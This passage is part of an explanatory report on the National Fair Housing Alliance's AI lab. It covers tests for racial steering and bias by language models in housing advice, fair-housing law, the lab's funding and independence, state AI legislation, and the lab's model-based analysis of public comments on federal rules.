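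In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues adapted the MIT test for a range of models, including newer ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model to choose from a fixed list of 20 neighbourhoods per city for Black and white users. Within a model family, larger models tended to favour white users more, even though they scored as less racist on a questionnaire designed for people.

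Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, found no racial steering in GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Lo gave the models 120 real New York listings for each of 150 invented renters and asked for the best five. Some requests carried a white-sounding name, some a Black-sounding name and some a mention of a housing voucher. None of Lo's 105 comparisons of the neighbourhoods the models chose was significant after correction for the number of tests. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the typical recommended area was 4.7 percent Black whether the renter's name sounded white or Black.

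Lo does not regard this as a contradiction of the lab's study. The models Lo tested could only rank listings Lo had picked, while the lab's models chose where to look, and steering may happen during that choice. The listings also left little room for steering. The recommended areas had a median household income of about $158,000 and were 38 percent non-white, compared with about $82,000 and 76 percent across New York.

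The use of names could be another reason for the null result. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. When a name signalled the user's race, Black and white users got much the same answers on average. The answers often differed when the prompt stated race outright or the user wrote in African American dialect. Housing may not follow the same pattern, but if it does, the lab's results overstate the steering of people whose race is signalled only by their name, and Lo's would miss the steering of people who mention their race.

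A conclusive test would let current models propose neighbourhoods freely, with race signalled in several ways. Lo did not run one, but considers a comparison of fixed lists and open-ended recommendations the most valuable next step. The closest test so far is a workshop demonstration at NFHA's 2026 conference, which used AI search with live internet access. According to *Code, Community, and Environment* in Akinwumi's newsletter, datawumi, a white home seeker who asked about New Orleans was shown only affluent, mostly white neighbourhoods, and not historically Black ones of equal character. The newsletter does not give the number of runs, so this result could be unrepresentative.

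### The tone of property descriptions

The lab had looked for bias in advertising before it turned to recommendations. For the 2025 poster *Assessing Sources of Bias*, Samad, Lam and colleagues had seven models describe 800 homes, 200 in each of the same four cities. They chose homes from zip codes with Black, Hispanic or white majorities and from integrated ones. Six versions of the prompt included or left out the zip code, the surroundings and the buyer's race.

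The descriptions were highly positive throughout, and their tone barely changed from one version to another. But naming a race led to more "language related hallucinations", a kind of invented content, even when the researchers hid the zip code. The steady tone is only mildly reassuring, because property advertisements are nearly always cheerful, and a cheerful one can still discriminate, for example by calling a home perfect for a young Christian family. A measure of sentiment cannot detect that, and the researchers planned to analyse the meaning of the descriptions next.

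### When a recommendation becomes steering

The Chicago families asked for good schools and safety. In a letter of 24 April 2026, the federal housing department (HUD, 2026) told the property industry that agents do not break the law merely by discussing crime or school quality. It criticised the National Association of Realtors for discouraging such talk and NFHA, by name, for telling agents to avoid crime and school data. The Realtors' association said it was reviewing the letter (Meenan, 2026, *HUD Delivers Rebuke to NAR on School and Crime Data Sharing*).

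HUD argues that steering requires unequal treatment and discriminatory intent. It relies on the Supreme Court's 1979 description of steering as sending buyers who want equivalent properties to different areas "according to their race". In HUD's view, an agent who points every client towards low-crime areas with good schools is not steering, because the agent treats all races alike. HUD also told the local agencies and non-profits it funds not to bring or uphold complaints based on agents sharing information about crime and schools equally with all clients.

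On this reading, a chatbot that sends everybody to whiter areas because they asked for good schools is not steering. The lab's results for white buyers would then be weak evidence of steering unless other buyers got different advice. The Chicago result would still be relevant, because Black families made the same request as everyone else and got different areas. However, HUD quotes a judicial opinion that acting "because of" race involves an intentional choice in which race plays some role in the person's thinking, and it is unclear how a court would apply that to software. NFHA would have an easier case under disparate impact, which does not require intent, but HUD is trying to remove disparate impact from its regulations.

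### Safeguards for companies and agents

Developers can screen a chatbot's output with the Fair Housing Classifier, an open-source tool released by the property-listing company Zillow (2024) that detects language in breach of anti-discrimination law. Its training data, *FairHome* (2024), contain 75,000 examples covering nine protected categories. Labels depend on context, so an example that mentions race or disability is not necessarily a violation. Developers who install the classifier decide what the chatbot does after a warning, according to Zillow's *Breaking new ground in generative AI*. Zillow combines the classifier with human review, as one of its vice presidents explained in the company's *From bias to balance*.

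A filter like this is useful against a chatbot that tells buyers which areas suit people of their race. It would have trouble detecting the steering in the Chicago case, because a list of five zip codes contains no discriminatory language and each family's list looks harmless on its own. The classifier might flag a request that names the buyer's race, but it would have less evidence if the chatbot had inferred race from earlier conversations. A company would still need paired tests to find that kind of steering.

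In a webinar for the Wisconsin Realtors Association, Akinwumi told estate agents that they remain responsible under the Fair Housing Act for what they do with a chatbot's answers: "your license does not transfer to the AI vendor" (Larsen, *The Fair Housing Question*, August 2026). He warned that phrases such as "good school" and "low crime area" can act as proxies for protected classes, and urged agents to find out how a model interprets them. Agents can ask the model to state its reasoning, though he considers this only a partial remedy. He also advised care in sharing details that identify a client, saying of racial steering that "the more you tell the system, the worse it becomes."

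The lab's study supports the warning about clients' identities much better than the warning about detail in general. In cities other than Houston, the models mostly did not steer buyers who gave a budget and a maximum commute. In Chicago, families who did not state their race but asked for good schools and safety got much the same areas as white families, so those requests alone did not send anyone to the South Side. The study gives little reason to think that adding a price limit and a commuting time makes steering worse when an agent leaves out the client's race.

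## The case for in-house expertise, and the work with industry and government

The steering study called for two kinds of knowledge. Somebody had to write the prompts and run the correlations, and somebody had to know which differences in the answers matter under fair housing law. NFHA employs people who can do both. The argument that civil-rights groups need technical staff of their own has four premises, which NFHA, Rice and Akinwumi have stated in different places:

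- models now make or shape housing decisions
- nobody can see the harm without testing
- outsiders know only what companies disclose
- legal and technical judgement have to meet in one team

### The argument for technical staff

Rice made the boldest claim about housing decisions when NFHA (2026) announced the lab's third symposium, saying that AI "now determines what opportunities are available" to millions of people. Akinwumi was more specific in Technical.ly's *Check out the winners* (2023), where he listed unfair credit scores, tenant-screening records that keep out renters of colour, mortgage approval systems, and rental advertising that never reaches people without broadband. The lab's *Civil Rights Standards are Mandatory in a Federal AI Policy* (2026) adds housing assistance and government benefits. A screening score may settle an application, but a chatbot's list of zip codes is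 one influence among several, so "shapes" fits these examples better than "determines", and the argument holds with the weaker word.

The need for testing is easier to show, because the researchers discovered the steering in Chicago only when they compared different families' lists. In its comments on the federal AI Action Plan, NFHA (2025) asked for standard criteria for testing and auditing AI systems.

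NFHA (2026) told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that Congress should consider simple disclosure measures, such as lists of the variables a model uses. *NFHA's AI Policy Principles* (2026) goes further and calls for rights of access to companies' internal information, including their audits and compliance reviews. But hiring a mathematician does not give a group access to a lender's files. The lab's comparison of five kinds of model had to use public records without credit scores or defaults. Technical staff become useful once a group has the information, because a list of 400 variables means little if nobody there can tell which ones stand in for race. So this premise supports putting disclosure laws ahead of hiring.

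Akinwumi's work depends most on the premise that engineers and lawyers should work in a single team. NFHA's speaker biography, *Michael Akinwumi*, says he "translates values and principles to math and code". For example, an engineer might find that dropping one input from a model halves the racial gap in approvals and slightly reduces accuracy. A lawyer then has to decide whether choosing the new model because it narrows the gap is disparate treatment, and the answer may depend on how the engineer found the model. If the lawyer gets involved only at the end, the engineer may already have built something the lender can't use.

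In Associations Now's *Housing Group Hosts Hackathon to Promote Tech Equity*, Akinwumi said that the people who develop solutions should represent the people affected, and that some lenders' modelling teams do not. He also said, in Civic Science Fellows' *Bridging the AI Divide, One State at a Time* (2025), that using AI responsibly is a collective job that does not require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics.

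### The same argument about government

NFHA had already applied this reasoning to federal agencies. In March 2024 the White House budget office told them to appoint chief AI officers within 60 days. In *From Policy to Practice*, Petrosyan and Akinwumi (2024) reviewed 16 appointees, focusing on those at eight agencies that affect housing. They compared the officers' public profiles with a model job description based on the federal orders, 14 private-sector job advertisements, 38 survey replies and seven interviews.

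Most of the profiles listed little applied work with AI, and few listed any experience in protecting civil rights. HUD's officer had been its chief financial officer and had no listed experience in AI or technology. The Justice Department's officer had a doctorate in computer science.

Petrosyan and Akinwumi acknowledge that they could judge people only on public information, so someone with a thin profile may still be qualified. They also warn of selection bias in the survey, which NFHA sent to its member organisations and advertised on its social media. Sixty-one percent of the replies came from people affiliated with consumer-rights groups, and one of the interviewees they quote is an NFHA data engineer. The interviewees also differed on what the job requires. One said that with a lawyer in the job "we'll be outrun by industry", while others put empathy or skill at getting a bureaucracy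 to act among the most important qualities.

A civil-rights group, like a government agency, has to take a vendor's word if it has no one who understands AI. For this reason, NFHA (2024) advised agencies to build enough expertise to check that vendors comply. But an agency can make disclosure a condition of a contract, whereas NFHA usually has to ask for information or sue for it.

### Professors, monitors and shared experts

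A civil-rights group could instead work with universities. Researchers at MIT designed the steering test that the lab later extended, and Coots and colleagues obtained a lender's repayment records. On this evidence, academics are at least as good at producing the research, but they are less likely to be available for a hearing at a week's notice. Academic publishing also rewards theory and novelty over practical effect, as Chambers (2025) points out in *Beyond Big Tech*.

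An independent monitor found a fairer model at the online lender Upstart, which an outsider with only HMDA data could not have done. But a monitor needs the company's agreement or a court order, and covers one company at a time. Somebody at a civil-rights group must also be able to judge whether the fairer model performs as well as the old one.

Groups can also share experts. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition, runs a Center for Civil Rights and Technology that does research, education and advocacy (Hendrix, *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*, 2026). In April 2024 the centre responded to a White House request for advice on buying AI (*The Center for Civil Rights and Technology's Comments to OMB*, 2024). NFHA's advice about vendors came out the same day and concerned the same request. The two groups duplicate some work, though a general centre is unlikely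 to know mortgage underwriting as well as NFHA does.

Chambers's study best shows what in-house staff add. She interviewed 23 people in the United States who had worked as technologists for advocacy groups. More than half described themselves as translators, turning a colleague's request into something they could build or explaining why the data would not support it. Her opening example is the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, which was suing over crowded prisons in 2020 when the court ordered the authorities to report Covid figures daily. More than a dozen unwieldy spreadsheets arrived each day. The group had started a data project in 2015, and its staff turned the spreadsheets into a public dashboard that journalists, defence lawyers and prisoners' families used. An academic partner could also have built the dashboard, but perhaps not as quickly.

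The interviewees also described drawbacks. Non-profits struggle to pay technologists, and managers without technical training struggle to choose them. Some interviewees worked alone, with nobody to learn from. One, who had worked on tenant-screening algorithms, wondered whether the organisation should house people instead. Chambers found many of her interviewees through contacts and prominent non-profits, studied progressive groups, and did not compare them with organisations that lacked technologists. Her interviews therefore show how such staff see their work, but provide much less evidence about whether it changes outcomes.

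The lab is big enough to avoid the worst of the isolation, although the arithmetic slips in its model-selection paper suggest that it could use more outside reviewers. The case for in-house expertise does not extend to every civil-rights group. A local fair housing centre with a handful of investigators would probably do better to hire another investigator and, when a case depends on an algorithm, call NFHA, whose lab serves its members as a shared expert.

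### A hackathon and three symposia

NFHA has also tried to recruit people and ideas from outside. In June 2023 it held a three-day Tech Equity Hackathon at American University in Washington, mainly for students and people early in their careers. It approached computer science departments at historically Black colleges to find participants. Akinwumi said the teams looked for racial disparities in a typical automated valuation model, software that estimates a home's value, and tried to measure them.

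The winners received $25,000 and the runners-up $15,000. According to Akinwumi, the winning team was the only one to use several machine-learning models to find what was driving the bias, and it wrote recommendations for specific federal agencies. He said some of the ideas would inform NFHA's proposals that year. Technical.ly gives no figure for the disparity.

The first annual Responsible AI Symposium followed in January 2024. Akinwumi later said NFHA began the series because of "the urgent need to ensure that AI protects and advances civil rights". The theme was tech equity, and NFHA's programme listed the heads of several federal financial regulators alongside staff from Zillow, Meta, JPMorgan Chase and Freddie Mac. It also scheduled the release of the study with FairPlay AI, the most concrete result of the three events.

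NFHA's *2025 Responsible AI Symposium* covered how government agencies can use AI safely and ended with a day of product showcases. Goby Homes won that year's start-up competition. In 2026, five more start-ups each had ten minutes to pitch and five to answer questions. NFHA (2026) says the competition exists to dispel the "myth" of an inherent trade-off between civil rights and innovation. Five hand-picked companies cannot settle whether that trade-off exists, and the lab's own comparison of models found a trade-off between refusals and accuracy.

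The 2026 event, titled "Zero Gap: Aligning AI with Civil and Human Rights", ran from 30 March to 1 April. Senator Chris Van Hollen was to give the keynote, and the advertised speakers included New Jersey's attorney general and staff from Google, Meta, Zillow and the insurer Nationwide. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve was listed again. Michael Hsu, acting comptroller of the currency in 2024, was now listed as a former official. NFHA had kept its contacts, but fewer of them ran federal agencies, which may be why it wrote in its welcome message that communities were turning to state leaders.

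### What Akinwumi means by alignment

The word "aligning" in the title echoes a theme Akinwumi had set for himself. On 31 December 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that 2026 would be his "Year of Alignment". Two days later he posted that it "must become the year of AI alignment", because AI systems needed "shared global guardrails". He asked whether governments would agree on rules before AI applications began enforcing human judgements without human consensus.

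AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. Akinwumi's posts use it to mean agreement between governments. The policy principles, which NFHA published in July 2026 with Akinwumi as a contact, use it to mean that a system complies, from design through updates, with applicable law, including the prohibitions on disparate treatment, disparate impact and discrimination by proxy.

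People can check a legal definition, but it changes when the law does. Under the CFPB's new rule, a car-loan model could reject far more Black applicants than necessary and still comply. NFHA avoids this by including disparate impact in the definition, but that makes the standard NFHA's reading of the law, which the CFPB disputes.

In its principles, NFHA also asks policymakers to require independent safety audits of all AI models before deployment, "not only frontier models". Taken literally, that would include a small credit union's scoring formula. Elsewhere in the principles, NFHA says small firms should face no unfair barriers to entry, but it does not explain how they would pay for the audits.

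### Sponsors, partners and independence

The 2026 symposium had eleven sponsors: Rocket, Nationwide, JPMorgan Chase, Zillow, Google, Meta, Truist, Airbnb, Bilt, Cotality and the National Association of Realtors. Rocket, JPMorgan Chase and Truist make mortgages. NFHA once sued Meta, then called Facebook, and reached an early settlement with Nationwide. Google and Meta make two of the models in the steering study. Zillow, Meta, Truist and Rocket also sponsored the first symposium, which NFHA said would not have been possible without its sponsors' support.

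Foundations have paid for some of the other work. The Ford Foundation funded the University of Michigan programme behind a joint survey of state bills, and the Rita Allen Foundation funded Akinwumi's fellowship at Rutgers. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, was due to appear in conversation with Akinwumi at a 2026 event, but the foundation is not among the event's listed sponsors. The bank Wells Fargo sponsored the study of federal chief AI officers.

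FairPlay AI has been the closest corporate partner. Its co-founder John Merrill took part in the mortgage study and the 2021 policy agenda, and he judged the hackathon. The agenda called for fair-lending tests, which would bring business to a company that works on algorithmic fairness. Merrill therefore has a commercial interest in the policy, though he may well be right about it.

NFHA gains data, modelling skill and a chance to make its case to companies that could change their products. The sponsors get a platform and an association with civil rights. At the 2026 symposium, three of the five people announced for the panel on AI governance and corporate social responsibility worked for sponsors. Critics have long argued that non-profits tame the movements they serve, and one of Chambers's interviewees, a digital-rights advocate, takes that criticism seriously.

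There is some evidence that the money has not kept the lab from speaking out. About two months after the 2026 symposium, the lab published its steering results for Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama alongside those for the other five models. HUD's chief AI officer was listed as a speaker in January 2024, and that summer NFHA pointed out in its study how little AI experience such officers had listed.

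It is hard to know which studies the lab could have run but didn't. Its published lending studies use pooled data or an imaginary lender, and do not name a lender whose model did badly. This is partly because public data don't include lenders' models, but it also suits the lenders that sponsor the lab. Some lenders hire the lab for audits, and Akinwumi advises AI companies that are not named in his biography.

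NFHA discloses its sponsors' names and thanks Wells Fargo at the end of the study of AI officers, but the symposium announcement gives no amounts. The study's ethics section covers consent and the researchers' own perspectives but not the funder. Publishing the sponsorship amounts, the companies Akinwumi advises, and the data behind each study would make the lab's independence much easier to judge.

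### Helping state legislators

The states matter more to NFHA now that it has fewer allies in federal agencies. For *Landscape of AI Legislation*, Knox (2025) worked with the lab to survey AI bills from the 2024 sessions of state and territorial legislatures. She used government websites and trackers kept by law firms and professional bodies, and counted only bills whose main subject was AI. She found 480, up from 135 the year before. Ten concerned housing, up from two. By March 2025, two of the ten had failed and eight were pending, including six about software that sets rents.

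The largest category was government use of AI, with 98 bills, or 20 percent. But NFHA says on its *Research* page that most of the bills sought to strengthen consumer protection. Knox names consumer protection as a leading theme of the bills introduced in early 2025, so the summary may mix up the two years. Her totals for bills adopted, enacted, adjourned, failed and pending do not add up to 480, whether or not the enacted bills are a subset of the adopted ones.

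Of the 170 unsuccessful bills, 135 lapsed at the end of the session rather than being voted down. Knox sees this as an opening for housing advocates, but it could equally mean that few legislators cared enough to hold a vote. State lawmakers' interest in rent-pricing software still kept growing. In *State Lawmakers' Concern with AI-Based Home Rental Pricing*, Clark (2025) counted bills on it in 23 states that year. Colorado's governor vetoed a ban, and New York's legislature passed one.

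In the University of Michigan's *State-level AI legislation can guide fair housing practices* (2025), Akinwumi argued that states can no longer treat housing and technology as separate policy areas. Reason Foundation's *Existing laws already fight AI housing discrimination* counters that AI only improves on older algorithms, that plaintiffs have already won a settlement under existing law, and that new state bills add confusion. The settlement is a fair point about discrimination that someone has discovered, but it does not help a tenant who never learns that an algorithm scored the application.

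Akinwumi's fellowship at Rutgers University's Eagleton Institute of Politics was meant to help legislators write better bills. The original plan, described in Civic Science Fellows' *Michael Segun Akinwumi*, was a guidance document. By March 2025 the plan had become an app. A user would choose a state and a sector (housing, finance or healthcare), and the app would collect the state's current AI bills, analyse them and suggest additions. For software that manages affordable housing, it might suggest rules to stop profit from overriding social responsibility, then break those rules down into penalties and a public reporting system. Users could ask for an explanation of the suggestions and challenge them.

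Akinwumi found that states differed too much for one set of recommendations, so he helped devise an AI Readiness Index. It scores each state on factors such as whether it has an AI task force, training for workers, data infrastructure and a framework for responsible AI. The app then recommends what the state can manage, which is practical but could mean that states whose residents have the least protection get the weakest advice.

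He justified the project by saying that only about 4 percent of state lawmakers have a background in science, engineering or healthcare, which leaves a "96 percent knowledge gap". A lawmaker's degree is a poor measure of knowledge, since legislators learn from staff and witnesses, and a nurse may know no more about machine learning than a lawyer does. Akinwumi's proposed remedy is more convincing. He wants every state to have a publicly funded policy office where scientists, engineers and civil servants share their expertise, similar to the White House's office for science and technology.

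### Counting comments on federal rules

In 2026, as part of NFHA's fight over disparate impact, the lab used language models to read the public comments on the HUD and CFPB proposals. Federal agencies must take such comments before they change most rules.

| | HUD proposal | CFPB proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Comments received | 1,109 | 64,502 |
| Comments analysed | 592, all those public by 23 February | 702, all original letters of 250 words or more |
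| Models | DeepSeek-v3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS, Llama 4 Maverick | Claude, DeepSeek, Gemma 3, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Result | Substantive opposition the largest class for every model | 93 to 96 percent opposed, depending on the provision |

For *At-Risk Communities & the Proposed HUD Rule* (2026), Mugge-Durum, Lam and Akinwumi asked each model to divide its confidence about how to classify each comment among five classes. Three were substantive opposition, moderate support and substantive support, with no class for moderate opposition. The other two were for comments that fitted none of these but supported or opposed the Trump administration. A comment counted towards a class only if the model's confidence passed a cut-off of 50 percent for Gemma, 61 percent for DeepSeek and 66 percent for the other two models. The researchers call their class definitions "ground truth", a term that normally means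 answers people have checked, and they report no test against human readers. They also describe low-income renters and veterans as protected classes, although neither group is one under the Fair Housing Act.

Lam, Mugge-Durum and Akinwumi (2026), in *The People of America Said No*, used a simpler method for the CFPB letters. Four models each classified whether a letter discussed disparate impact, discouragement or special purpose credit programmes, then whether it supported or opposed the change. The researchers averaged the results and checked a sample by hand, but they do not report the sample size or error rate. Agreement between the models is only partly reassuring, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes.

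Even so, with opposition at 93 percent or more, modest errors would not change which side had the majority among those letters. But Lam and colleagues also draw a conclusion about what "the people of America" think, which the comments don't measure. The 702 letters are about 1 percent of the comments, and the length requirement favours organisations and professionals. People choose to write to an agency, often because a campaign asked them to, and 21,755 of the comments came from templates. Mugge-Durum and colleagues draw the same unsupported conclusion when they tell HUD that the public is largely opposed to the rollbacks.

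A federal agency has to answer the significant arguments against a proposed rule, regardless of how many people make them. Lam and colleagues write that the scale of the opposition "establishes" that the CFPB made clear errors of fact, but the number of letters doesn't show whether their objections are right. The models would have been more useful for the court case if they had listed each distinct objection in the letters and checked whether the final rule answered it.

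NFHA was a party to both disputes. It had filed a comment against the HUD proposal, and Mugge-Durum and colleagues cite that letter as their example of commenters' concern for low-income renters. It sued the CFPB a week before the lab published the second analysis, in which Lam and colleagues recommend much the same relief as NFHA sought in the lawsuit. They disclose the suit and say that their recommendations parallel it.
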